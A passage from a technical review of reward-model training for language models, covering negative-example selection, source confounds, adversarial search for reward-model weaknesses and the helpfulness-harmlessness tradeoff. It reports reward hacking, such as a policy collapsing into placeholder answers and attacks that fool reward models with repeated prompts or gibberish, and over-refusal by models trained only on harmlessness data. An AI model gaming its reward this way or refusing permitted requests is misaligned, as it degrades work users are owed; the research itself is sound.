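| As unlabeled (non-negative version) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| With a model of who reacts | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

R² also penalizes predictions that are too low overall, so part of this gain may not affect ranking. But tests with trained policies suggest a real improvement. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.926 for safety on HarmBench when trained with the last kind of reward model, compared with 0.838 for the first. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² grew from about 0.10 when 90% of satisfied users reacted to about 0.65 when only 10% did, and the rate on real products can be far lower.

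A more basic difficulty is that copies reveal only the product qa. If 90% of users like a response and 5% of those users copy it, the data look the same as if 5% like it and 90% of those copy it. Swapping the two networks' estimates therefore does not change the fit to the data. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its probabilities are already correct. On real data, a developer would probably need some explicit ratings to check which network had learned what users like.

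### Human answers against a model's own samples

The same problem arises when a developer uses human-written answers as positives and the language model's own samples as negatives. This data is easy to collect because nobody has to judge the samples, and it may work while the language model is weak. But if a dataset of simple multiplication problems has one sample for each correct human answer, and 95% of the samples are right and indistinguishable from the human answers, the reward model's best prediction for a right answer is 1 / 1.95 = 0.51. The reward model can then improve mainly by learning any differences between how people and the language model write.

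One way to avoid this is to leave the samples unlabeled. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes a method that uses one answer from a stronger model as the positive example for each prompt. The small model then ranks its own samples with that answer as a guide, so a sample doesn't count as bad merely because the small model generated it.

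Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, change the question instead. Their reward model, POLAR, reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and scores how likely it is that both came from the same policy. In pre-training, it sees two responses from one language model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another, B₁. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁))

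where the first response in each bracket is the reference. B₁ is a negative example only in relation to A₁. With a reference from the second model, it could be the positive one, so the label doesn't imply that the response is bad.

However, this stage matches responses to the reference by which model wrote them, regardless of whether they are correct, so it doesn't teach POLAR to judge quality. Dou and colleagues therefore fine-tune POLAR on human rankings of three responses from one policy. The best response serves as the reference, and POLAR is trained to score the second-best above the worst.

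They tested the result on human preferences, again giving POLAR the top-ranked response as a reference. The 7-billion-parameter version chose correctly between the next two responses 81.0% of the time on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. The other models were also given the reference if it improved their results, but they hadn't been trained to use one, so the comparison favors POLAR.

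POLAR also improved policies. Training Llama-3.1-8B against it raised the average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.36 to 56.33, while the strongest competing reward model reached 49.64. With another policy, InternLM3-8B, Dou and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what mattered:

| Reward model | Policy's score, 1.8-billion-parameter reward model | Policy's score, 7-billion-parameter reward model |
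|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Human rankings only | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings with a reference | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Pre-training, then human rankings with a reference | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pre-training added 2.4 to 3.2 points, and the reference added 1.0 to 1.9. Reward models without pre-training were still competitive at predicting human preferences, so testing only preference prediction would have missed most of the difference. Imitating the reference responses left the policy at 56.44, no better than its starting score.

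## How the choice of negative examples shapes the learned preference

A reward model learns whatever separates the good responses from the bad ones in its training data, so the choice of bad responses matters as well as how they are labeled. Suppose every training pair compares A ("408") with D, the fluent answer to a different question. A reward model that checks only whether a response is about multiplication would fit these pairs perfectly, and would score B ("398") as high as A.

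For a simple reward model this can be made exact. Let the score be a weighted sum of features such as topic, length and correctness:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

With the pairwise loss, a training step on one pair changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × (f_chosen − f_rejected)

If a simple reward model has fixed features and the two responses in each training pair never differ in one of them, that feature's weight never changes, so the model learns nothing about it. A real reward model builds its own features and starts from a language model that has already learned something about arithmetic and manners. What it learns about one fault can therefore carry over to related ones, though only experiments can show how far.

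Developers get bad responses in six main ways:

| Kind of negative | Example for "What is 17 × 24?" | What separates it from a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own failure | 340 + 58 = 398 | One slip in the working |
| A weaker model's output | 17 + 24 = 41 | A crude mistake, and probably a different style |
| Answer to another prompt | "The capital of Peru is Lima" | The topic |
| Corruption by rule | Right working, final number changed to 418 | The answer contradicts the working |
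| Minimal edit | A right solution with one step rewritten | The rewritten step |
| Failure found by search | "Let's work through this carefully", and no answer | Whatever the reward model overlooks |

### Too easy and too hard

Under the pairwise loss, a pair's gradient shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises further above the negative's. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs have easy negatives with a score gap of 6, and the other 10 have hard negatives with a gap of 0.5. The easy pairs contribute 90 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.22 to the total gradient, and the hard pairs contribute 10 × 0.38 = 3.8. Easy pairs therefore make up 90% of the data but supply only about 6% of the gradient. Once the reward model can recognize off-topic answers, training on more of them will teach it very little.

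The obvious remedy is to keep only the negatives that the reward model gets wrong, but this also collects false negatives. Suppose 5% of the responses labeled bad are really as good as the chosen ones, and the reward model scores half of these above their partners. It also misranks 10% of the responses that really are bad. Among the pairs it gets wrong, the share of false negatives is

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.21

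If the reward model improves until it misranks only 2% of the bad responses, the share rises to 0.57. As the reward model improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are labeling errors, so a developer who selects hard negatives needs an independent check that they are bad.

### Failures that language models produce

Sampling from the policy and keeping the responses that fail a check takes the fewest resources. The reward model then trains on the current policy's mistakes, which are the ones it will have to score at the start of reinforcement learning. This method yields no negatives on problems that the policy always solves, and the mistakes become outdated as the policy changes. A weaker model produces more failures, but they tend to be cruder, and the reward model may learn to recognize the weaker model's style. This risk exists whenever positives and negatives come from different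 sources.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, compared ordinary wrong answers with wrong answers made to look right. They first trained a reward model on right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write wrong answers that the reward model would score highly. A well-formatted wrong answer earned 1, plus bonuses for a high reward-model score and for coherent reasoning. A right answer earned only the coherence bonus, and a badly formatted answer earned −1.

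The team used the results as rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct answers as the chosen ones. Each target model had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on seven tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Target model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary failures | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
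| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Using ordinary failures as negative examples in DPO made all three models worse. Plausible wrong answers gave results 0.8 to 4.4 points better than ordinary failures, but improved on the starting point by about half a point or less. The abstract reports a gain of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but in the results for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.03 is the gap to a different baseline, which imitates wrong solutions. DPO uses no separate reward model, so these results are only indirect evidence about how a reward model would learn.

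The two kinds of negative also contained different mistakes. A language model classified most errors in the ordinary failures as faulty logic and most in the plausible ones as wrong facts, theorems or definitions. Di and colleagues also report that their reward model scored the plausible answers much like correct ones, partly by design, since the generator was rewarded for raising those scores.

One ablation shows how much damage false negatives can do. It removed the requirement that the generated answers be wrong and applied DPO directly to the original Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average on the mathematics tests fell from 33.28 to 26.99, whereas the full method raised it to 34.53. The six-point drop suggests that training made correct solutions less likely. The paper instead attributes the drop to a missing contrast between chosen and rejected responses, but that would leave the model about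 where it started.

### Answers to other prompts

Off-topic negatives require no new data, because a developer can take them from elsewhere in the same dataset. Their labels are also nearly always correct. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used them in *RRM* to stop a reward model from relying on shortcuts such as length. If 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a model can be right 80% of the time by picking the longer response and ignoring the prompt.

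The researchers started with about 700,000 preference pairs. To each prompt's own two responses, they added the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples. This gives six responses and 15 possible pairs, 14 of them new. Eight of the new pairs contain an on-topic response and an off-topic one, and the researchers labeled the on-topic response as preferred, even if annotators had originally rejected it. The other six contain two off-topic responses, which they labeled as a tie.

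Across the eight winning pairs, any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt is as common in the winning responses as in the losing ones. Each response wins on its own prompt and loses on other people's prompts, which means that long responses, for example, lose as often as they win.

Most of the new pairs were likely to be too easy, so the researchers ran their first model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the original pairs, so about a third of the checked pairs were kept. Many of the kept pairs were probably ties, since a model that has only learned to pick winners will rarely predict a probability near 0.5.

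Both models started from Gemma-2-9b-it and read the two responses side by side, instead of scoring each one separately. Their accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With answers to other prompts | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The policies improved more than the reward model did. With DPO on pairs that each reward model had labeled, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties made almost no difference (51.7%), so most of the gain came from the off-topic negatives. Much of it seems to come from correcting for length, because ODIN, which does only that, reached 48.3%.

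The four-point drop in reasoning fits the idea that a reward model learns only the faults it is shown. Right and wrong solutions to a problem are both on topic, so the new pairs don't help the model tell them apart, and they dilute the pairs that do. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest instead that shortcuts affect mathematics and coding less, which would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

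They also claim to prove that the new data removes every influence of such shortcuts on the learned preference, but this claim is too strong. The original pairs, in which about 60% of the chosen responses are longer, remain in the training data. A network can identify these pairs because both responses are on topic, and it could still use length to choose between them.

### Why the opponents can change the ranking

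The choice of negatives can change the preferences a reward model learns even if every label is right and the data is unlimited. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves this for models trained with the pairwise loss when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry form, meaning that no set of scores reproduces the probability of every preference.

Let P(y beats z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z, and let π(z) be how often z turns up in the comparisons. Each comparison between y and z moves the score of y in proportion to P(y beats z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)), the actual win rate minus the predicted one. At the best scores these contributions cancel, which gives

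Σ π(z) P(y beats z) = Σ π(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

where both sums run over all responses z. The best reward model therefore predicts each response's average win rate correctly, though it may be wrong about particular opponents.

The theorem follows from this equation. Suppose the model is wrong about y against one opponent z. Its errors on other opponents must cancel that one, because the average is right. Now make z more common and everything else rarer in proportion. The error on z counts for more, the errors no longer cancel, and the old scores stop being the best ones. The best reward model thus depends on which responses were compared. (The theorem states that the gap between y and z itself changes. The proof shows only that the gap between y and some response does.)

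The right-hand side of the equation grows with r(y), so the best reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses the developer sampled. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short, correct answer to a detailed one with a small mistake. The developer compares these two with each other, with an off-topic answer and with an expert's answer. Either the off-topic answer or the expert's answer makes up 70% of the responses in the comparisons, and the other three answers make up 10% each.

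| Response | Beats the off-topic answer | Beats the expert's answer | Average win rate, off-topic answer common | Average win rate, expert's answer common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 85% | 40% | 74.5% | 47.5% |
| Detailed, with a slip | 99% | 10% | 79.3% | 25.9% |

The reward model prefers the answer with the minor error if the two answers were mostly compared against off-topic ones, and the correct answer if they were mostly compared against expert ones. More comparisons of the same kind would only strengthen whichever ranking it had learned.

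A group's preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model even when each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three options from best to worst as y₃, y₁, y₂; y₂, y₃, y₁; and y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁, so no set of scores can represent all three majority preferences.

One recommended approach is a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would prefer. It can learn each pair's probability separately, so with enough data, the mix of responses each one is compared with hardly affects the learned preference. With limited data, the mix should still matter, because the model needs examples of a kind of comparison to learn it.

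### Corruptions and small edits

To teach a reward model to penalize a particular fault, a developer can insert that fault into a good response. A program can do this by changing a number or deleting a condition, so the developer knows exactly what is wrong. But the model may learn to detect the edit instead of the fault. For example, if the program replaces only the final answer, the model can learn to spot answers that contradict their working, and will miss a solution whose mistake carries through to the final answer.

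A language model can write more natural negatives. *Cooper* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a plausible but wrong solution of about the same length as the right one, so that the reward model can't use length to tell them apart. But the prompt also asks for wrong reasoning throughout, so the reward model may learn little about solutions with a single mistake.

Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, combines several kinds of hard negative. It has 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that use software tools. The runs come from three sources:

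- 70% are unaltered runs by several language models, which contain natural mistakes.
- 22% are edited runs. For a minimal edit, a language model takes a high-scoring run and adds one fault to the text the user sees, such as following a condition that the user has since changed. It leaves the record of tool calls and results alone.
- 8% have a fault inserted by rule, such as a wrong budget, a claim to have used a tool that doesn't exist, or a failed call repeated without changes.

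The researchers discarded an edit if it changed the user's request, contradicted the tool results by accident, or left obvious traces in format or length. Language models then scored every run, and a separate check confirmed which run in each pair was better. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs and agreed substantially with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.71 to 0.86). The researchers take this as evidence that the labels are reliable, but they don't report how often the two people agreed with the labels.

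Guessing would score 50% on the benchmark. The table shows two reward models that give each run a single score and two language models that compare the runs directly.

| Evaluator | Average | Hard planning over several turns | Recovery from errors | Useless or missing tools | Refusing unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (score) | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (score) | 66.5 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 56.9 |
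| Qwen-Plus (comparison) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5, since superseded (comparison) | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of all the evaluators. On unsafe requests, all six single-score reward models scored between 49% and 59%. This category has only 51 pairs, and its rejected runs are nearly twice as long as the chosen ones, so a reward model that scores long responses higher would do badly for that reason alone. GPT-5's lead in this category also warrants some caution, because a newer model from the same family helped label the data.

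Evaluators tended to mistakenly reward agents for calling tools they didn't need, repeating a failed call, and completing a plan after the user had changed it. Ordinary conversation data contains no responses that are bad for these reasons. The mistakes are what we would expect if the evaluators had never seen such faults, but the researchers didn't test whether training a reward model on their negative examples would eliminate them.

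Success on the benchmark seems to carry over to practical use. Five evaluators each tried to pick the best of four runs by an agent on another test of tool use. Picking at random gave a score of 49.3. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model raised it to 52.1 and Qwen-Plus to 55.1, while always picking the best run would have given 61.5.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

All the methods so far depend on a developer or a language model to think of the fault. A policy in training can produce faults that nobody thought of. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generative reward model that accepted meaningless placeholders as correct final answers. The policy collapsed into producing only these placeholders before finishing one pass through its 100,000 training examples. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found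 that other generative reward models also accepted superficial answers, and greatly reduced this weakness by adding suitable examples to their training data.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for such faults before the real policy does. They train an attacking policy with the reward

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is a constant. The attacker earns this only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. It therefore looks for responses that one model likes and the other strongly dislikes.

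The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models of the time. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B accepted text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed the attacks in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, so a fixed list of bad responses would miss many weaknesses. In a separate test on 128 prompts, answers to other prompts never fooled the reward model, which confirms that those negatives are easy to reject.

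The team added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as rejected responses, each paired with an ordinary response to the same prompt. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so that benchmark would not have shown most of the benefit.

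No one checks the labels of these negatives individually. The method treats strong disagreement between the reward models as a sign of bad quality. This seems reasonable for the attacks, where disagreement and true quality had a correlation of −0.70. For ordinary responses the correlation was only −0.05, so the same rule would pick ordinary negatives almost at random. The method also misses faults that neither reward model detects. The procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble each other.

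Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search in both directions, for bad responses with high scores and for good responses with low ones. Their method, REFORM, starts with the 5% of training pairs that have the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. To find a good response with a low score, a policy trained on the preferences writes a new response one token at a time. At each step, the method takes the five most likely tokens and picks the one with the lowest value of

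r − α log(probability of the token)

where r is the score of the text so far and α controls how strongly the method favors likely tokens. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favor unlikely tokens if α is positive.) To find a bad response with a high score, a policy trained on reversed preferences writes the text, and the method picks tokens that raise the score. A new response counts as a failure only if it reverses the original ranking. The researchers then retrain the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together.

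REFORM was tested on two safety datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and PKU BeaverTails. Its search enlarged the training sets by only about 10%, whereas the version of *RRM* it was compared with used eight times the original data. The robustness tests altered good responses by padding them, misspelling or repeating harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average, the REFORM models lost less accuracy than either ordinary reward models or those trained with the *RRM* data, although capitals remained a weak point. The training examples had not been chosen to show these changes, so what the models learned carried over to changes they were not specifically trained to handle.

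Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so both drops could be due to chance.

In one published failure, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers and cause a panic. A refusal with erratic capitals scored −1.2, while the original chosen and rejected responses scored 3.3 and 2.1. The paper attributes this failure to the capitals, but the original pair suggests a simpler problem, because both responses help with the attack. A reward model that trains on this pair learns which kind of help annotators preferred, but not that helping is wrong.

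Pathmanathan and Huang also tried a version that takes less compute, training the existing BeaverTails model further on the new pairs alone. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. In the new pairs, the good responses are ones the reward model had scored low and the bad ones are ones it had scored high, so training on nothing else can reverse much of what it had learned.

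## Combining positive and negative examples from different sources

Developers often take good examples from one source and bad examples from another, such as human-written answers and a language model's failed attempts. This gives the reward model a shortcut, because it can predict the label from the answer's source. Suppose a dataset has equally many positives and negatives, and people wrote 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, while a language model wrote the rest. A reward model could then label 90% of the examples correctly just by recognizing whether a person or a language model wrote them.

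A classifier that recognizes only the writer would minimize cross-entropy by scoring human text log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 and model text −2.2. The gap is

log(0.9 / 0.1) − log(0.1 / 0.9) = log 81 ≈ 4.4

This classifier is right 90% of the time without using any information about quality. Switching to the pairwise loss doesn't help. If the developer pairs positives and negatives at random, the chosen response is human-written and the rejected one model-written in 81% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 1%. The reward gap between human-written and model-written responses that minimizes the loss is log(0.81 / 0.01) = log 81, the same as before.

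A network that also judges content adds that evidence to the evidence from who wrote the answer, at least if the two are independent for a given label. A model-written answer then ties with a human one only if its content suggests odds of being good that are 81 times as high. This does little harm when the content is decisive, as with "408" and "398". But if the content of a model-written essay suggests only five times the odds of a human-written one's, the human-written essay still ranks higher.

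Although a model writes all of a policy's responses, some contain slang, a typo or a personal anecdote, and these would score higher because they look more human-written. The policy would learn to produce such features, which could add up to 4.4 points of reward without improving quality. The writer's part of the score would cancel in comparisons if all the responses looked equally model-written. If the positives came from a strong model and the negatives from a weak one, the policy would instead learn the phrases and layout that the strong model uses most.

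### Evidence that models learn the source

The most detailed measurements come from text retrieval, where a model scores how well a document matches a search query. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained retrieval models on relevant documents and, for each query, 15 irrelevant documents from the real collection and three that a language model wrote to look relevant. The table shows ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

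| Irrelevant documents in training | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Model-written only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |

When all the negatives were model-written, a document's source perfectly predicted its label, and the trained models were nearly useless. All the test documents come from the real collection, so recognizing model-written text can't help rank them. Adding three model-written negatives to 15 real ones lowered the results on three of the four datasets.

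At the start of training, a model-written negative had slightly more weight in the loss than a real one, but by the end it had less than a hundredth as much. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that model-written negatives still did harm, because their gradients grew relative to those of real negatives and drifted away from the direction that improves relevance judgments. The falling weights and growing gradients are hard to reconcile, since a negative's gradient in this loss is proportional to its weight. The published gradient sizes probably leave out the weight. If so, most of the damage may happen early, while the model is still learning the shortcut.

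In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three language models to choose the better of two products, each carrying the name of an invented shop. The label was correct in every pair, and only the share of better products that came from a target shop varied. The researchers then offered the models equally good products from both shops. After training with a 50% share, the models chose the target shop about half the time. With an 80% share they chose it 70% to 75% of the time, and with a 20% share 25% to 29%. Since DPO uses the pairwise loss, correct labels alone probably don't keep a reward model from learning a source preference either.

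Malik and colleagues found that reward models favor text from the language model they were built on slightly more than other reward models do. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open language models, also favored Tulu's responses more than models trained on the Skywork data did.

Balancing the writers across positive and negative examples may not be enough if a language model assigns the labels. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), language models used as judges share a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Such a judge could favor model-written examples when labeling, which would again confound the label with who wrote the text.

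### Intended and unintended features

Sources differ in tone, length and layout, so a reward model can favor one source without identifying it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied such features in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 marked each response for the two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 unintended ones, such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a reward model's score, with the prompt and other features held constant.

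When an open-source reward model trained on other data was also trained on these pairs, the effect of harmlessness, an intended feature, rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points. The effect of eloquence, an unintended feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The trained model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, but many of those labels may be wrong. GPT-4 rated the two responses as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. When it picked one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model misranked both times. The vote of ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF* flagged a similar share of Anthropic's data, about 25%.

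Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a response sounded had a clear effect, and they raised the odds of a new mistake by just 12% to 13%.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found larger effects in four reward models trained on the Skywork data. They tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because both came from the same language model, so the rewriting itself could not serve as a cue.

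The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models'. The imbalance in the training data was sometimes small. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon tests.

### Breaking the link between source and label

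The most direct remedy is to collect both labels from every source in equal shares. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, this left no preference between the invented shops and removed the models' existing preference for Amazon. When the products were equally good, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time before training and 50% to 52% of the time after balanced training.

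A developer who already has unbalanced data can reweight it. In the opening example, 200 responses would include 90 human positives, 90 model negatives, 10 human negatives and 10 model positives. Counting each of the 20 rare responses nine times removes the link between writer and label, but it makes training noisier. The usual formula for the effective number of examples gives

(180 × 1 + 20 × 9)² / (180 × 1² + 20 × 9²) = 360² / 1,800 = 72

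so the 200 responses are worth about 72 equally weighted ones. The developer could also train only on pairs with a single writer, where the writer can't explain the label. With random pairing, that leaves 18% of the pairs.

Developers can also create new pairs to counter a particular shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

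The increases for lists and flattery follow from the design. In the new pairs, only the rejected response has the feature, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. The original models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was weaker, so training on the new pairs overcorrected. GPT-4o also rewrote only the rejected responses, which links its writing to the rejected label. Adding the feature to the chosen response equally often, and rewriting both responses, would avoid both problems.

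Removing cues to the source is harder. Song and colleagues hid web addresses and shop names from language models searching for products, hotels and papers, which narrowed the gap between favored and disfavored sources by about 12 percentage points. In ordinary text, however, the style reveals the source.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tried two ways to make the writer harder to detect. In the first, the language model identified what a query required, then wrote a document that violated one requirement but imitated the style of real documents. In the second, an extra term in the loss spread out the scores of model-written documents so that a score revealed less about the writer. Plain mixing scored 53.2 on TriviaQA. The first method raised this to 57.6, the second to 57.1, and both together to 59.0, compared with 56.8 for real negatives alone. But without real negatives, the improved model-written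 ones still gave results near zero on TriviaQA, so improving them doesn't remove the need for both labels from each source.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a limit of all methods that target one cue. Reward models typically rely on several correlated features, so suppressing one can lead the policy to optimize for another.

### When sources disagree about what is good

Sources can also apply opposite criteria. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes two datasets in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers then treated as the rejected response. Refusals therefore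 tend to be rejected in the first dataset and preferred in the second.

Suppose a reward model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A share h of its pairs comes from the helpfulness data, where complying always wins, and refusing always wins in the rest. The best gap is then

r_comply − r_refuse = log(h / (1 − h))

With an even mixture, the gap is 0 and the reward model scores complying and refusing equally on every prompt. Multiplying the harmlessness loss by λ lowers the gap by the same amount, log λ, on every prompt. A reward model can favor complying with some prompts and refusing others only if it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

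Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 42,000 comparisons, varying the split between helpfulness and harmlessness data in steps of 10 percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. Raising λ, the weight on the harmlessness loss, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. The researchers suggest that reward models may first classify the prompt and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better. Adding comparisons of summaries did not harm large models, so mixing datasets is not a problem in itself.

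Some early policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as seeking therapy. Bai and colleagues attribute this to having crowdworkers always pick the more harmful response. The data therefore included examples of what to avoid but rarely a skillful reply to a harmful request, such as an explanation of what is wrong with it. A flat refusal was easy to learn and already scored very high. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. For future data, Bai and colleagues recommended asking crowdworkers for the best response instead.

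Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared 54 small reward models trained on Anthropic's data. They conclude that mixed training often makes a reward model worse than one trained on a single criterion. Their results on XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts support a more favorable view:

| Training data | Correct when it should refuse | Correct when it should respond | Average |
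|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The models trained on one criterion favor nearly the same behavior on every prompt. Only the mixed models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to a useful degree.

Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the harmlessness-only models did better than the helpfulness-only models on trick questions where the worse response looks more helpful, scoring 74% compared with 23% on one set. The researchers interpret this as robustness. But the harmlessness-only models picked the better response in only 18% of the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, so they may simply prefer responses that look unhelpful.

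The criteria did interfere with each other inside the networks. About half of the neurons that mattered for either criterion mattered for both, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the others lowered scores by at most 1.2. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-criterion model into the mixed one, the activity from the two models tended to move harmlessness results in opposite directions, but this pattern was weak on helpfulness tests. Competition for neurons would also help explain why mixing did less harm to the larger models in Anthropic's experiments.

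### Keeping the criteria apart

Developers can avoid these contradictory labels by scoring each criterion separately, so that the same refusal can score high for harmlessness and low for helpfulness. One way is to train a separate model for each criterion, as Dai and colleagues did for helpfulness and harm. Using one network with a separate output, or head, for each criterion takes less compute. Developers can also state the criterion in the prompt, as they do with judges that follow a rubric.

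With separate scores, the developer sets the balance after training:

score = w_help × r_help + w_harmless × r_harmless

Suppose complying with a request scores 2 points higher than refusing on helpfulness and 3 points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, refusing scores 1 point higher overall. If the developer doubles the weight on helpfulness, complying scores 1 point higher. In a single reward model trained on mixed data, the mixture determines this balance, so changing it requires retraining.

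The weights work as intended only if the two scores have comparable scales. Under the pairwise loss, a criterion on which annotators mostly agree produces larger score gaps than one on which they often disagree, which gives it more influence than its weight suggests. Developers therefore need to check the spread of each score before choosing the weights.

### One reward model for three kinds of label

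Even sources that share a criterion can put "bad" at different levels. The answer "398" gets a 0 from an answer checker, might get a 1 out of 4 from an annotator, and may be the chosen response when its rival is off topic. Converting all of these to 0 or 1 would give the same response contradictory labels. A developer can instead treat each label as a different measurement of one underlying score r:

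- **Binary label from source k:** P(label is 1) = σ(r − b_k), where b_k is the source's cut-off.
- **Rating:** P(rating is at least j) = σ(r − τ_j), with a higher cut-off τ_j for each higher rating.
- **Comparison:** P(first response wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

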